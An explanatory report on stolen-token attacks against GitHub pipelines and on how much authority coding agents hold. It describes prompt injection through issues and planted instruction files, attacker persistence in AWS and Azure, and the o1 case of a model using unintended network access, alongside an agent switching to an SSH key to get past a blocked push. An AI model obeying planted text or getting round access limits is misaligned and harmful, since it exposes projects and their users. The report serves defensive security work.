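The published counts don't separate these causes. To separate them, someone would need to know which repositories had workflows and secrets, what each token could do, and which pushes GitHub rejected. GitHub is in the best position to work this out.

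### Two waves after GitHub's hold

In July 2026, GitHub introduced a hold on suspicious workflow runs to counter this kind of attack. GhostAction's return and wfx-loot both came after that change, and at least 1,835 runs succeeded in November, which is a serious failure of the protection.

It is less clear why the safeguard failed. A script added to an existing workflow may be harder to recognise than a new malicious workflow, although wfx-loot typically added about 1,500 lines. This explanation fits GhostAction poorly, because the October attacker reused a workflow file name from 2025. Alternatively, the attackers may have copied some users' browser sessions along with their tokens, which would have let them approve held runs themselves. SafeDep's advice to end the sessions of affected accounts would guard against this, but the advice isn't evidence that it happened.

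The hold may still have stopped many other runs, which could explain part of the gap between the 8,093 repositories and the 1,835 known runs. Checking this would require GitHub's own count of held runs.

### Forged status checks

Zorz reports that the wfx-loot script forged passing status checks to get past branch protection. A status check is a pass or fail result that a pipeline or an outside service attaches to a commit.

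A branch rule that requires passing tests relies on the recorded commit status, and GitHub doesn't rerun the tests to verify it. GitHub accepts statuses from tokens with permission to write them so that outside services can report their results. The `repo` scope of a classic PAT includes that permission, while a fine-grained PAT needs it separately.

A project can make forged checks harder to submit by accepting a required check only from a particular GitHub App, but this doesn't help if the attacker can change the test itself. A forged check also doesn't satisfy a requirement for another person's approval, though even that requirement may not stop a compromised bot. Bailey (2026) notes in *wfx-loot* that the stolen tokens included some for bot accounts with permission to bypass branch protection.

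After an attack, a project should check whether anyone merged a commit because of a forged pipeline result. Revoking the token prevents new forgeries but doesn't remove the merged code.

### Cloud access that outlives the secrets

Victims usually rotate stolen secrets, replacing each one and revoking the old value. This works if the attacker has only copied them. The wfx-loot script also tried to change who could log in to the victim's cloud accounts, and rotating secrets doesn't undo such changes.

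One method rewrote the conditions in an AWS role's trust policy so that the role accepted any AWS account, including the attacker's. The attacker could then still use the role even if the project replaced every password in its pipeline. The script could also create new long-lived AWS access keys, which the owner might miss when replacing the old ones.

On Azure, the script added a new trusted identity to an application. Azure would then accept OIDC logins from workflows in the compromised repository that met the attacker's trust condition. Anyone who could still run such a workflow could get back into Azure.

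According to Root.cz, the script could make these changes only where the cloud credentials it found had sufficient permissions, so push access alone wasn't enough. A pipeline role that could replace a website's files but not edit roles or create keys wouldn't have let the attacker make them.

Recovery therefore has to cover the GitHub account, the secrets and the cloud settings, preferably in that order:

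1. Revoke the compromised account's tokens, SSH keys, app authorisations and sessions. If the attacker can still push, the next job can collect the replacement secrets.
2. Replace every secret and cloud credential that the affected jobs could reach. Bailey stresses that this includes more than the ones the workflow named.
3. In each connected cloud account, look for new keys, trusted identities and changes to trust policies, and remove them.

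In the 771 repositories where the attacker used npm's installation scripts, the malicious code could also run on the computer of any developer who installed the project's dependencies. SafeDep advises treating those machines as compromised. Replacing a token on such a machine before cleaning it could give the attacker the new one.

Some victims of GhostAction hadn't finished the first step, or even removed the workflow, when the wfx-loot attack began. Zorz reports that accounts affected by GhostAction in October were significantly more likely to be affected again in November. The wfx-loot attacker inserted the new script into GhostAction's leftover workflow files in more than 100 repositories. Aikido thinks different attackers were probably responsible for the two campaigns. They may have obtained the same stolen tokens from the same source, and many of those tokens could still be used to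 push code a month later.

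## Coding agents that hold write tokens

Many of the tokens stolen in these campaigns probably came from developers' computers. A coding agent running there can often use the same tokens, and its user wants it to. The user may ask it to change only one file, but the login on the machine allows pushes to every repository the user can write to. How much access the agent has beyond what the task needs depends on where it runs and whose credential it uses.

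GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can all run on a developer's machine, on a company-hosted machine, or as a job in a project's pipeline.

### On the developer's machine

An agent in a terminal runs commands as the developer. When it pushes, Git uses the login or SSH key already on the machine, so GitHub treats the push as the developer's own. The agent can push to any branch the developer can, and workflows start without anyone's approval. It can also change workflow files if the login has the `workflow` scope or if it pushes with an SSH key, which apparently doesn't need that scope.

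The main limit on a coding agent is its own permission prompts. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot's command-line version asks before it modifies files or runs commands that may be dangerous, and it needs permission to leave the directory where it started. Users can turn the prompts off with a single option, and typically do so for "autopilot" mode, in which the agent finishes a task without asking about each step.

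GitHub's servers don't enforce these prompts. GitHub (2026) calls the approvals for agents that manage issues "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change an issue can do so directly instead of suggesting the change, and an agent with a write token can likewise push directly.

A limit enforced outside the agent is stronger. In an NVIDIA tutorial, a user gives Claude Code a personal access token and asks it to push a file from inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access. Although the token permits writes, the push fails because the sandbox's default policy only allows reading from GitHub, and a proxy blocks the request before it reaches GitHub.

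### On a hosted machine

Copilot cloud agent works on a temporary machine and accepts tasks only from people with write access. It can push to one branch in one repository, either the branch of an existing pull request or a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`. It receives only the Actions secrets in an environment called "copilot", not those of the repository or organisation.

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot's pushes like an outside contributor's, so workflows don't run until a person approves them. Copilot can propose changes to workflow files, and GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to these changes because approved workflows may have access to secrets.

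Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this approval so that Copilot's work gets tested sooner. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. The agent still can't push to main, but turning off the approval removes the secrets' most important protection from code on the agent's branch.

Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code keeps the user's GitHub token on Anthropic's servers, and a proxy adds it to requests from the session's machine. Malicious code on that machine therefore can't copy the token, though it may be able to send requests through the proxy.

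When Claude finishes a task, it pushes a new branch, and the user can review the changes before opening a pull request (Anthropic). Under GitHub's usual rules, a workflow that runs on any push would have started by then. Organisations that run these sessions on their own machines decide how pushes work, according to Anthropic.

The hosted agent can get its access from the Claude GitHub App or from the developer's own login. A copy of the product's documentation, *Claude Code on the web*, describes a setup command that sends the developer's `gh` login token to the hosted service. This avoids installing the app but gives the service all of that token's permissions. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes a narrower design for a competing agent, which pushes with a token that represents the user but is limited to permissions that both the user and the app have.

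GitHub also lets Claude and Codex work in repositories as third-party agents. Since June 2026, it has scanned the code they write for vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and exposed credentials, as it already did for Copilot (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). Scanning can catch a bad change, but it doesn't limit what the agent's credential can do. For any agent connected through an app, including Codex, those limits come from the permissions the owner accepted and the repository's rules.

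### As a pipeline job

A workflow can start an agent when somebody opens an issue or a pull request. The agent runs on the same machine as the job's other steps, so it may be able to access the job's GITHUB_TOKEN and secrets. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Claude Code's action in September 2026, along with 2,200 for Codex's and 1,600 for Google's Gemini.

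Until June 2026, one of those secrets was often a personal access token. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that turns plain-language instructions into workflows, needed one to run. GitHub then announced in *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) that GITHUB_TOKEN was enough and that the organisation would be billed for the AI. In July, GitHub (2026) made the same change for Copilot CLI in Actions.

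Switching from a PAT to GITHUB_TOKEN reduces the agent's authority, because GITHUB_TOKEN expires much sooner and gives access to much less than most PATs. It can still push code and tags if the job gives it write permission. Projects that switched also have to delete the old PAT to get the full benefit.

Agentic Workflows also separate the agent from its writes. The agent runs in a read-only job, and a second job makes the changes it requests, which GitHub calls "safe outputs". GitHub recommends this over running Copilot directly in a workflow step, which gives the agent broad access to the job's environment.

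Claude Code's action is an exception to the GITHUB_TOKEN pattern. In Anthropic's setup guide for GitHub Actions, users install the Claude GitHub App, which can read and write code, issues and pull requests. Installing it also grants permissions that other Claude features use, and an older list of these included write access to workflows. Pushes made with the app's token start new workflow runs, unlike those made with GITHUB_TOKEN.

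| Agent | Credential | Branches it can push to | Can it change workflow files? | Do its pushes start runs without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three on a developer's machine | The developer's login or SSH key | Any that the developer can | Often | Yes |
| Copilot cloud agent | A token for one repository | One | It can propose changes | Only if an administrator allows it |
| Claude Code, hosted by Anthropic | The Claude app or the developer's `gh` login | Normally a new branch | Depends on the credential | Yes, under GitHub's usual rules |
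| Claude Code's action | The Claude app | Any that branch rules allow | Depends on the app's permissions | Yes, under GitHub's usual rules |
| Codex's action, or another agent, with GITHUB_TOKEN | GITHUB_TOKEN | Any that branch rules allow, if the token can write | No | No |

In June 2026, GitHub added the approval step for pull requests that a job opens with GITHUB_TOKEN. Before then, these pull requests ran no workflows, so people could accidentally merge them untested (GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026)).

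### How often agents change pipelines

Agents occasionally change pipeline definitions in ordinary work. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied 33,596 pull requests that five agents had opened in popular GitHub projects and found that 2,383 (7%) changed a pipeline definition. Pipeline definitions were about 1% of the files the agents changed, since YAML files made up 3.25% and only a third of those defined pipelines. (The abstract gives 3.25% as the share for pipeline files alone, but according to the detailed counts it covers all YAML files.) Almost all of the pipeline changes were to GitHub Actions workflows.

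Projects merged 68% of the pull requests with pipeline changes and 72% of those without. Merge rates differed much more between agents. Projects merged Copilot's pull requests more often when they included pipeline changes (59% against 41%), and Codex's less often (77% against 83%). About 75% of workflow runs succeeded in both groups, and Ghaleb concludes that agents' pipeline changes are as reliable as their other code.

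A successful run is weak evidence that a workflow is secure, because a workflow that gives every step a write token can still pass all its tests. An agent could also make a failing check pass by changing the workflow that runs it, so a project also needs someone to read the change.

In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) examined merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in two datasets, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, limited to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. About 4.5% of agents' pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure, compared with 3.3% of humans' pull requests. They counted pipelines, containers, deployment scripts and descriptions of cloud resources as infrastructure. Most of the agents' infrastructure changes involved the pipeline.

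Large changes tend to attract more attention, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Soualhi and Suleiman paired each of these pull requests with one that changed only application code. The two had to come from the same agent and match in programming language type, part of the project, approximate number of application files and whether they changed tests. The table shows how many received a formal review from someone other than the author, and how many were merged without any outside comment or review.

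| Dataset and authors | Pairs | Reviewed: code only | Reviewed: infrastructure too | No outside input: code only | No outside input: infrastructure too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDev, agents | 687 | 47.5% | 53.1% | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| MOSAIC-3M, agents | 80 | 52.5% | 36.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| MOSAIC-3M, humans | 79 | 72.2% | 73.4% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Agents' pull requests that touched infrastructure got somewhat more review than those that didn't in AIDev, but much less in MOSAIC-3M. The MOSAIC-3M result comes from 80 pairs, so the fall from 52.5% to 36.2% amounts to 13 pull requests. The rise in unreviewed merges narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

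The mix of agents may also explain some of the difference. Codex wrote 77% of the AIDev pull requests, and nearly all of Claude Code's were excluded because their file data was missing. In MOSAIC-3M, Claude Code and Devin wrote about two-thirds of the agents' share. Comparing each agent with itself doesn't remove the differences between the two samples, so it is still unclear whether infrastructure changes by agents get extra attention.

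There is stronger evidence that agents' work gets less review overall. Among 2,232 MOSAIC-3M pull requests from people and agents with no formal role in the project, 82.7% of those from people received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of those from agents. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review were 64% lower for agents.

These figures cover only merged pull requests, so they leave out those that reviewers rejected. They also describe public projects and the agents of mid-2025, and some of the "human" authors may have used AI without saying so. Private companies with stricter rules could have quite different results.

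### Planted instructions

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of an issue as text, and it may follow the wrong ones. If an issue asks for the project's password, the model may comply where a developer would ignore the request. Planting text to make a model do this is called prompt injection.

Isbarov and colleagues ran real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories to test agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. They tried eleven attacks five times each. At least one serious attack worked against every provider's agent.

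The attacks' success depended heavily on where the attacker put the instructions. Projects often keep a file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that tells agents how to work in the repository. If an outsider's pull request adds such a file and the workflow checks out the pull request's version of the code, the agent can load the outsider's text as the project's own guidance. Both attacks that used such a file worked against seven of the nine models tested, while instructions in the pull request's text or in an issue never worked against six of the nine.

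Some attacks obtained the job's token. A reviewing agent needs to read code and post comments, but these agents could also run commands on a machine where the checkout step had left a copy of GITHUB_TOKEN. Other attacks didn't need the token because they caused the agent to overlook a security flaw in the same pull request.

Isbarov and colleagues then tried defences against nine attacks that arrived by pull request:

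| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Normal reviews that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Checkout step doesn't leave its token behind | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Also restrict the agent's tools and remove instruction files | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Also run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The first defence is a one-line setting with no drawbacks. The last defence stops the agent from reviewing strangers' work, which many public projects want it to do. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, but the tests didn't cover that defence.

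Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, another of the newer models tested, failed against both. Five attempts are also too few to show that an attack never works, since zero successes in five attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%. The providers know about the flaws and may have fixed some of them.

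In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such weaknesses are. Their program scanned 13,392 workflows that used AI, tracing text that outsiders control into prompts and then into later steps. It flagged 519. After manual review, the researchers judged 496 of these exploitable, including 343 that were previously unknown. In early disclosure results, 26 maintainers had replied and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed.

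In 419 of the 496 cases, the danger came from what the workflow did with the model's answer. For example, one job might ask a model to choose labels for an issue, and the next might put the answer into a command. This can happen even if the model has no token, because the later step runs with its job's permissions. Removing the agent's write access is not enough if a later step uses the agent's output without checking it.

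Many of these flaws would let an attacker do little more than label issues or post comments, but 307 involved running commands or other tools. Of the 1,033 ready-made AI actions that Wang and colleagues examined, only 21 offered a check on who had triggered them, so few protect projects that forget to restrict access.

Wang and colleagues, drawing on an analysis by Snyk, describe an attack on Cline that began with instructions planted in an issue, which an AI agent processed in the project's pipeline. The attack then reached the release workflow through the pipeline's shared cache, and an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool appeared on npm on February 17, 2026. The agent wasn't part of the release workflow, but the shared cache gave it effective authority to publish.

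A similar flaw in a popular action could affect many more projects. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that Anthropic's repository for the action used a vulnerable workflow that could have let an attacker inject malicious code. Projects that used the action might then have run that code in their own pipelines, as happened with tj-actions.

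### Mistakes

Giving an agent more access than it needs can also cause damage without an attacker. Suppose a developer asks a local agent to prepare version 2.0, meaning only that it should update the version number and changelog. The project's contributor guide says that preparing a release ends with pushing a tag, so the agent pushes one, and the release workflow publishes an untested version. A person new to the project could make the same mistake. If the agent's token couldn't create tags, the push would have failed and the agent would have stopped.

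GitHub warns that Copilot's command-line version may suggest commands that delete files or format a drive, and it holds the user responsible for the commands that run. This rule is reasonable when the user reads each command, but it protects the project much less in autopilot mode, where the user sees the result only after the agent has finished.

### Working around an obstacle

An agent may also understand that something is off limits and work around the restriction to complete its task. For example, if GitHub refuses a push because a token can't change workflow files, a local agent might try again with the developer's SSH key. To the agent, this can look like ordinary debugging, since developers also switch credentials when a push fails.

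The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) provides evidence of this behaviour outside repositories. It describes a hacking exercise in which the o1 model had to retrieve hidden text from a program on a test network. The program failed to start, so the task was impossible as set. The model searched the network, found a management interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program in a way that revealed the text.

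OpenAI considered this harmless and close to ordinary troubleshooting, but the model had used access that its testers never meant to give it. This single case involves a 2024 model, so it doesn't show how often current coding agents do the same. In a repository, a token with surplus permissions could give an agent unintended access, as the open interface did here.

### The comparison with a developer

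An agent using a developer's login has no more authority than the developer. The developer could also push a bad workflow, misread an issue or publish by accident, and companies accept that risk with every person they hire. If one careless push could endanger a project, its rules were too weak even before developers used agents on it.

Hosted agents can be safer than human colleagues. Copilot cloud agent can't push to main, and by default its code can't reach the pipeline until a person approves. GitHub signs the agent's commits, names the person who requested the work, and links each commit to a session log. Few human developers leave such a complete record of why they changed a line. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that the person who requested a pull request can't approve it, so a required approval has to come from someone else.

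This argument holds up well for hosted agents with those settings left on, but less well for local ones. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* notes that decisions made in a local session are lost unless somebody commits them, and GitHub attributes the push to the developer. A secret that has left the pipeline also stays compromised, however well the session was logged. As for review, around half of the agents' infrastructure changes in the 2025 data were merged without any outside comment.

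With the same write access, an agent reads far more text from strangers than most developers do, including issues, web pages and the files of unfamiliar packages, and it may treat some of that text as instructions. Its changes can also be merged faster than anyone can check them. In both of Soualhi and Suleiman's datasets, half of the agents' infrastructure changes that nobody else looked at were merged within about half an hour.

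The number of sessions matters too. If each session has a small probability p of a serious misuse of the token, and sessions are independent, the probability of at least one misuse in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent session had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure (an invented figure), a developer who runs ten sessions would have about a 1% chance of at least one failure, and a company that runs a thousand would have about a 63% chance. Real sessions aren't fully independent, because many use the same model and may read the same planted text. One malicious instruction file could therefore mislead every agent that opens it on the same day.

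## Working out what one agent's token grants

The damage from one misuse depends on what the token gives access to, which its owner can work out before giving it to an agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that uses GitHub through an MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's functions to a language model as tools. A user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user connected it with a classic PAT that has the `repo` scope, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in all of the user's repositories.

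That is far more access than the task requires, even counting only what the token can do directly. Any of those repositories may also hold a secret that grants access to something else.

### The procedure

Start with a set that contains only the token. Then add to the set in rounds, applying three rules each time:

1. For each credential in the set, add every repository it can push to.
2. For each of those repositories, add every secret that a job could read after a push with that credential. If the credential can change workflow files, this means every repository secret and every organisation secret available there. Otherwise it means the secrets named by existing jobs that a push can start. An environment's secrets count only if the set already contains whatever its rules require.
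3. For each secret, add what it opens, such as a package, a server, a cloud role or another token.

Stop when a round adds nothing. If t is the token and Aₙ is the set after n rounds, the procedure is:

A₀ = {t}

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ push(Aₙ) ∪ read(Aₙ) ∪ open(Aₙ)

Here push, read and open stand for the three rules. The final set, where Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ, is called a fixed point because applying the rules again leaves it unchanged. The procedure always ends because no round removes anything and the number of repositories, secrets and packages is finite.

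This final set is the token's effective authority. Parkinson and colleagues define the term similarly, as all the operations an agent can cause at a given moment, directly or through any credential within its reach. If an agent runs on a developer's machine, the set should therefore start with every credential it could use there, not only the one its owner meant it to use.

Repeating the rules also catches access that requires a combination of credentials. For example, if an environment requires a reviewer's approval, its secrets stay out of the set in the first rounds. If a later round adds a reviewer's classic PAT, the holder may be able to both push a job and approve it, so the next round has to add the environment's secrets.

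SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes an intrusion, which Google had reported, in which attackers followed such a chain. They controlled one GitHub account and took a second PAT, tied to a service account, from a stored secret. They used that PAT to assume an AWS role that trusted GitHub's OIDC tokens, and from there reached the victim's production cloud. A list of the first account's permissions would not have included this cloud access.

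SpecterOps, a security company, sells software that draws these routes as a graph. Its documentation page *Computed Edges* shows how much work the first two rules can take. It says a single permission is "necessary but not sufficient" to establish who can push to a branch. The software first collects everything a role inherits from other roles. It then checks two barriers on each branch, required reviews and limits on who may push, and a person has to get past both. Applying a branch protection rule to administrators stops them from bypassing the review requirement, but they can still bypass the limits on who may push.

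For the second rule, SpecterOps' *GH_HasSecret* links each repository to all its repository and organisation secrets, and each environment to its own secrets. This works for people with the write role, but it overstates which secrets a token without the workflow permission can access.

Rules that protect main usually don't change the number of secrets a token with write access can reach, as SpecterOps' *Mitigating Controls* confirmed in tests on live repositories. The only branch protection that kept secrets from someone with write access was a rule that applied to all branches and blocked the creation of new ones.

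### An invented example

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a fine-grained PAT for one public repository, which contains a JavaScript package. The token can push code and change workflow files, but it can't start a workflow by hand, and the release workflow starts only by hand. The repository has four secrets, none of them in an environment:

- an npm token that can publish the package
- a key for the staging server, where the team tries out new versions
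- a key for posting messages in the team's chat
- a classic PAT that belongs to a bot account

The test job runs on every push. It uses the bot's PAT to read the project's issues so it can skip tests for known bugs. Only workflows that people start by hand use the other three secrets.

The bot can push code and workflows to 12 other repositories, but not to this one. Each of the 12 has three secrets of its own, also outside any environment, and five use one of these secrets to publish a package. All 36 secrets are different, and none gives access to another repository.

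| Round | What the rules add | Repositories | Secrets | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent's token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The repository it can push to | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The four secrets that a pushed job can read there | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | The npm package, and the bot's 12 repositories | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Three secrets from each of the 12 | 13 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | The packages that five of the 12 publish | 13 | 40 | 6 |
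| 6 | Nothing | 13 | 40 | 6 |

The set also includes the staging server and the chat, which the table doesn't count. The company issued the token for one repository, but the token's holder can reach 13 repositories, 40 secrets and six packages.

### What each change removes

The next table repeats the calculation after changes to the settings. The second and third rows each make one change to the starting settings. The last two rows each add to the changes in the row above.

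| Settings | Repositories | Secrets | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| As issued | 13 | 40 | 6 |
| Agent's token loses the workflow permission | 13 | 37 | 5 |
| Agent's token keeps that permission, but a short-lived read-only token replaces the bot's PAT | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Publishing also moves to trusted publishing, behind an environment with a reviewer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent's token also loses the workflow permission, and no job that a push starts names a secret | 1 | 0 | 0 |

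Removing the workflow permission is the quickest change, but it achieves little on its own. It stops the agent from adding a job that requests the npm token, the staging key or the chat key, but the agent can still edit a test script, and the test job that runs the script has the bot's PAT. That PAT can change workflows in the other 12 repositories, regardless of the agent's own token permissions.

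Small differences in the settings could cancel this improvement. If the bot could also push workflows to the first repository, the result would go back to 13, 40 and 6. The same would happen if the test job's GITHUB_TOKEN had the old read-and-write default instead of the read-only access this calculation assumes. The altered script could then use that token to start the release workflow and the other manual workflows on the agent's branch, which would expose all three secrets and the package again.

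Replacing the bot's PAT reduces the agent's reach by far the most. It removes access to 12 repositories, 37 secrets and five packages, even though the agent's own token stays the same. The test job only needs to read issues in its own repository, so its GITHUB_TOKEN is enough. The company then deletes the secret and revokes the PAT.

The replacement would be harder if the job had to read a private repository elsewhere, because GITHUB_TOKEN can't do that. A GitHub App with read access could, but the company would have to store the app's private key as a secret. The result would be 1, 4 and 1, still much better than the original 13, 40 and 6, but the agent could also read the private repository. In October, GitHub (2026) released several changes to apps to help developers move off classic PATs and request fewer sensitive permissions.

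Trusted publishing removes the stored npm token, and the reviewed environment prevents the agent from publishing through its own job. The review requirement works only if the agent's token doesn't belong to a reviewer who can approve their own jobs.

A company that can't yet adopt trusted publishing can use the tokens introduced in GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), which can submit a package version for approval but can't publish it. The token would still count as a secret, so the result would be 1, 3 and 0. The zero would slightly understate what the token grants, because it can still mark versions as deprecated and change which version people get by default. npm also plans to stop automated tokens that skip two-factor authentication from publishing directly, targeting January 2027. After that, a stored token may no longer be enough to put a package in the set.

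The last row combines two changes because neither is enough alone. If the agent could still change workflows, it could add a job that references the staging key. If a job that runs on every push already referenced that key, the agent could get it by editing a script the job runs.

The order of the changes affects how much each one seems to contribute. Making both changes in the last row first would produce 1, 0 and 0, even with the bot's PAT and the npm token still stored. But that result would depend on one missing permission. If somebody later issued the agent a new token with the workflow permission on, the result would return to 13, 40 and 6. After all the changes in the table, the same mistake would give 1, 2 and 0.

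### What the count misses

The result is what Miller and Shapiro call a conservative bound. If the owner has listed every route, the agent cannot reach any package outside the set. It may also be unable to reach some packages inside the set, for example because GitHub holds a suspicious run in a public repository.

The count covers what the holder can do alone, so it leaves out bad code that somebody later merges. With the safest settings in the table, the agent can still open a pull request with a harmful change to the build script. If a colleague merges it and starts a release, the release job runs the change, and the package reaches users with a valid approval. The same can happen without a merge if main accepts direct pushes. GitHub lists people who approve and merge their own pull requests among the threats to repositories.

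It is more useful to judge separately how carefully people review the agent's work than to add a rule that assumes every reviewer approves whatever arrives. Under that rule, the set would include nearly everything the project can do, whichever token the agent held, and the count would no longer help anyone choose between settings.

Some secrets and packages also matter more than others. Someone with a stolen chat key might post a misleading message, while someone with a stolen npm token could put malicious code on thousands of computers. Suppose the package in the first repository has a million users and the other five have ten users each. Trusted publishing would then protect the most people, even though replacing the bot's PAT would still remove the most items.

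Several researchers have proposed weights for this. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and handle the sensitivity of the data separately. Moazen and colleagues rate permission to write a repository's contents as critical and permission to read them as low risk. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 and limits an agent to resources that fit within its remaining budget. Everything already used by the agent and the agents before it in a delegation chain counts against that budget, so handing work to a second agent doesn't renew it.

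Any such weights depend on judgement, and a precise total can hide a poor guess. For a set of 40 secrets, it may be enough to mark the few that could affect customers and check whether each change removes them from the set.

An outsider can read a public repository's workflows and learn the names of its secrets, but can't see what each secret gives access to, who can bypass a branch rule, or which jobs can assume a cloud role. Even the repository's administrator may not know which repositories the bot's PAT can access.

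Parkinson and colleagues consider a complete accounting of an agent's authority an open research problem, because a system that issues credentials can measure only the authority it has issued. Tools may hold credentials of their own, and a confused deputy may act for the agent without appearing in any list. SpecterOps also notes that if an organisation makes a secret available to all its repositories, someone who can create a repository there can read it. A token that can create repositories may therefore give access to secrets that checking the existing repositories on the list would not reveal.

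When a setting is unknown, the safe choice is to assume it allows access and mark the result as uncertain. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) takes a similar position on its method for finding risky combinations of permissions, which identifies arrangements that deserve review but doesn't show that anyone has misused them.

### Questions for the owner

Before issuing a write token to an agent, its owner should be able to answer these questions:

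1. Which repositories does the task require, and which can the token push to? An agent may use the extra access even if it doesn't need it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.
2. Does the agent have to change workflows? If not, the token shouldn't have that permission.
3. Which secrets can a pushed job read? The answer has to include workflows on old branches, organisation secrets, and anything stored on a self-hosted runner.
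4. What does each of those secrets open, and who can confirm it? If nobody knows what a PAT can reach, the owner should replace it before issuing the agent's token.
5. Can anything in the set publish a package or change a production system? If so, somebody other than the agent should have to approve it, using a login that the agent can't use. The reviewer also needs time to read the change. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests.
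6. Which other credentials are on the machine where the agent runs? A narrow token offers little protection if the agent can also use the developer's SSH key.
7. How long does the agent need to be able to write? In a simulated example by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent fixing a failed build borrows write access for six minutes and then gives it up. Requesting it at the outset for 20 minutes would have left it available for more than three times as long.
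8. If the token leaked today, who would replace everything it opens, and how long would that take? GitHub's *Hardening repositories against credential theft* advises owners to treat all of a compromised repository's secrets as compromised. In the example, that advice covers four secrets in the first repository, and the bot's PAT extends the work to 36 more.
9. Who will repeat the calculation when somebody adds a secret, a workflow or a repository? One new PAT in the test job could undo all the changes in the example.
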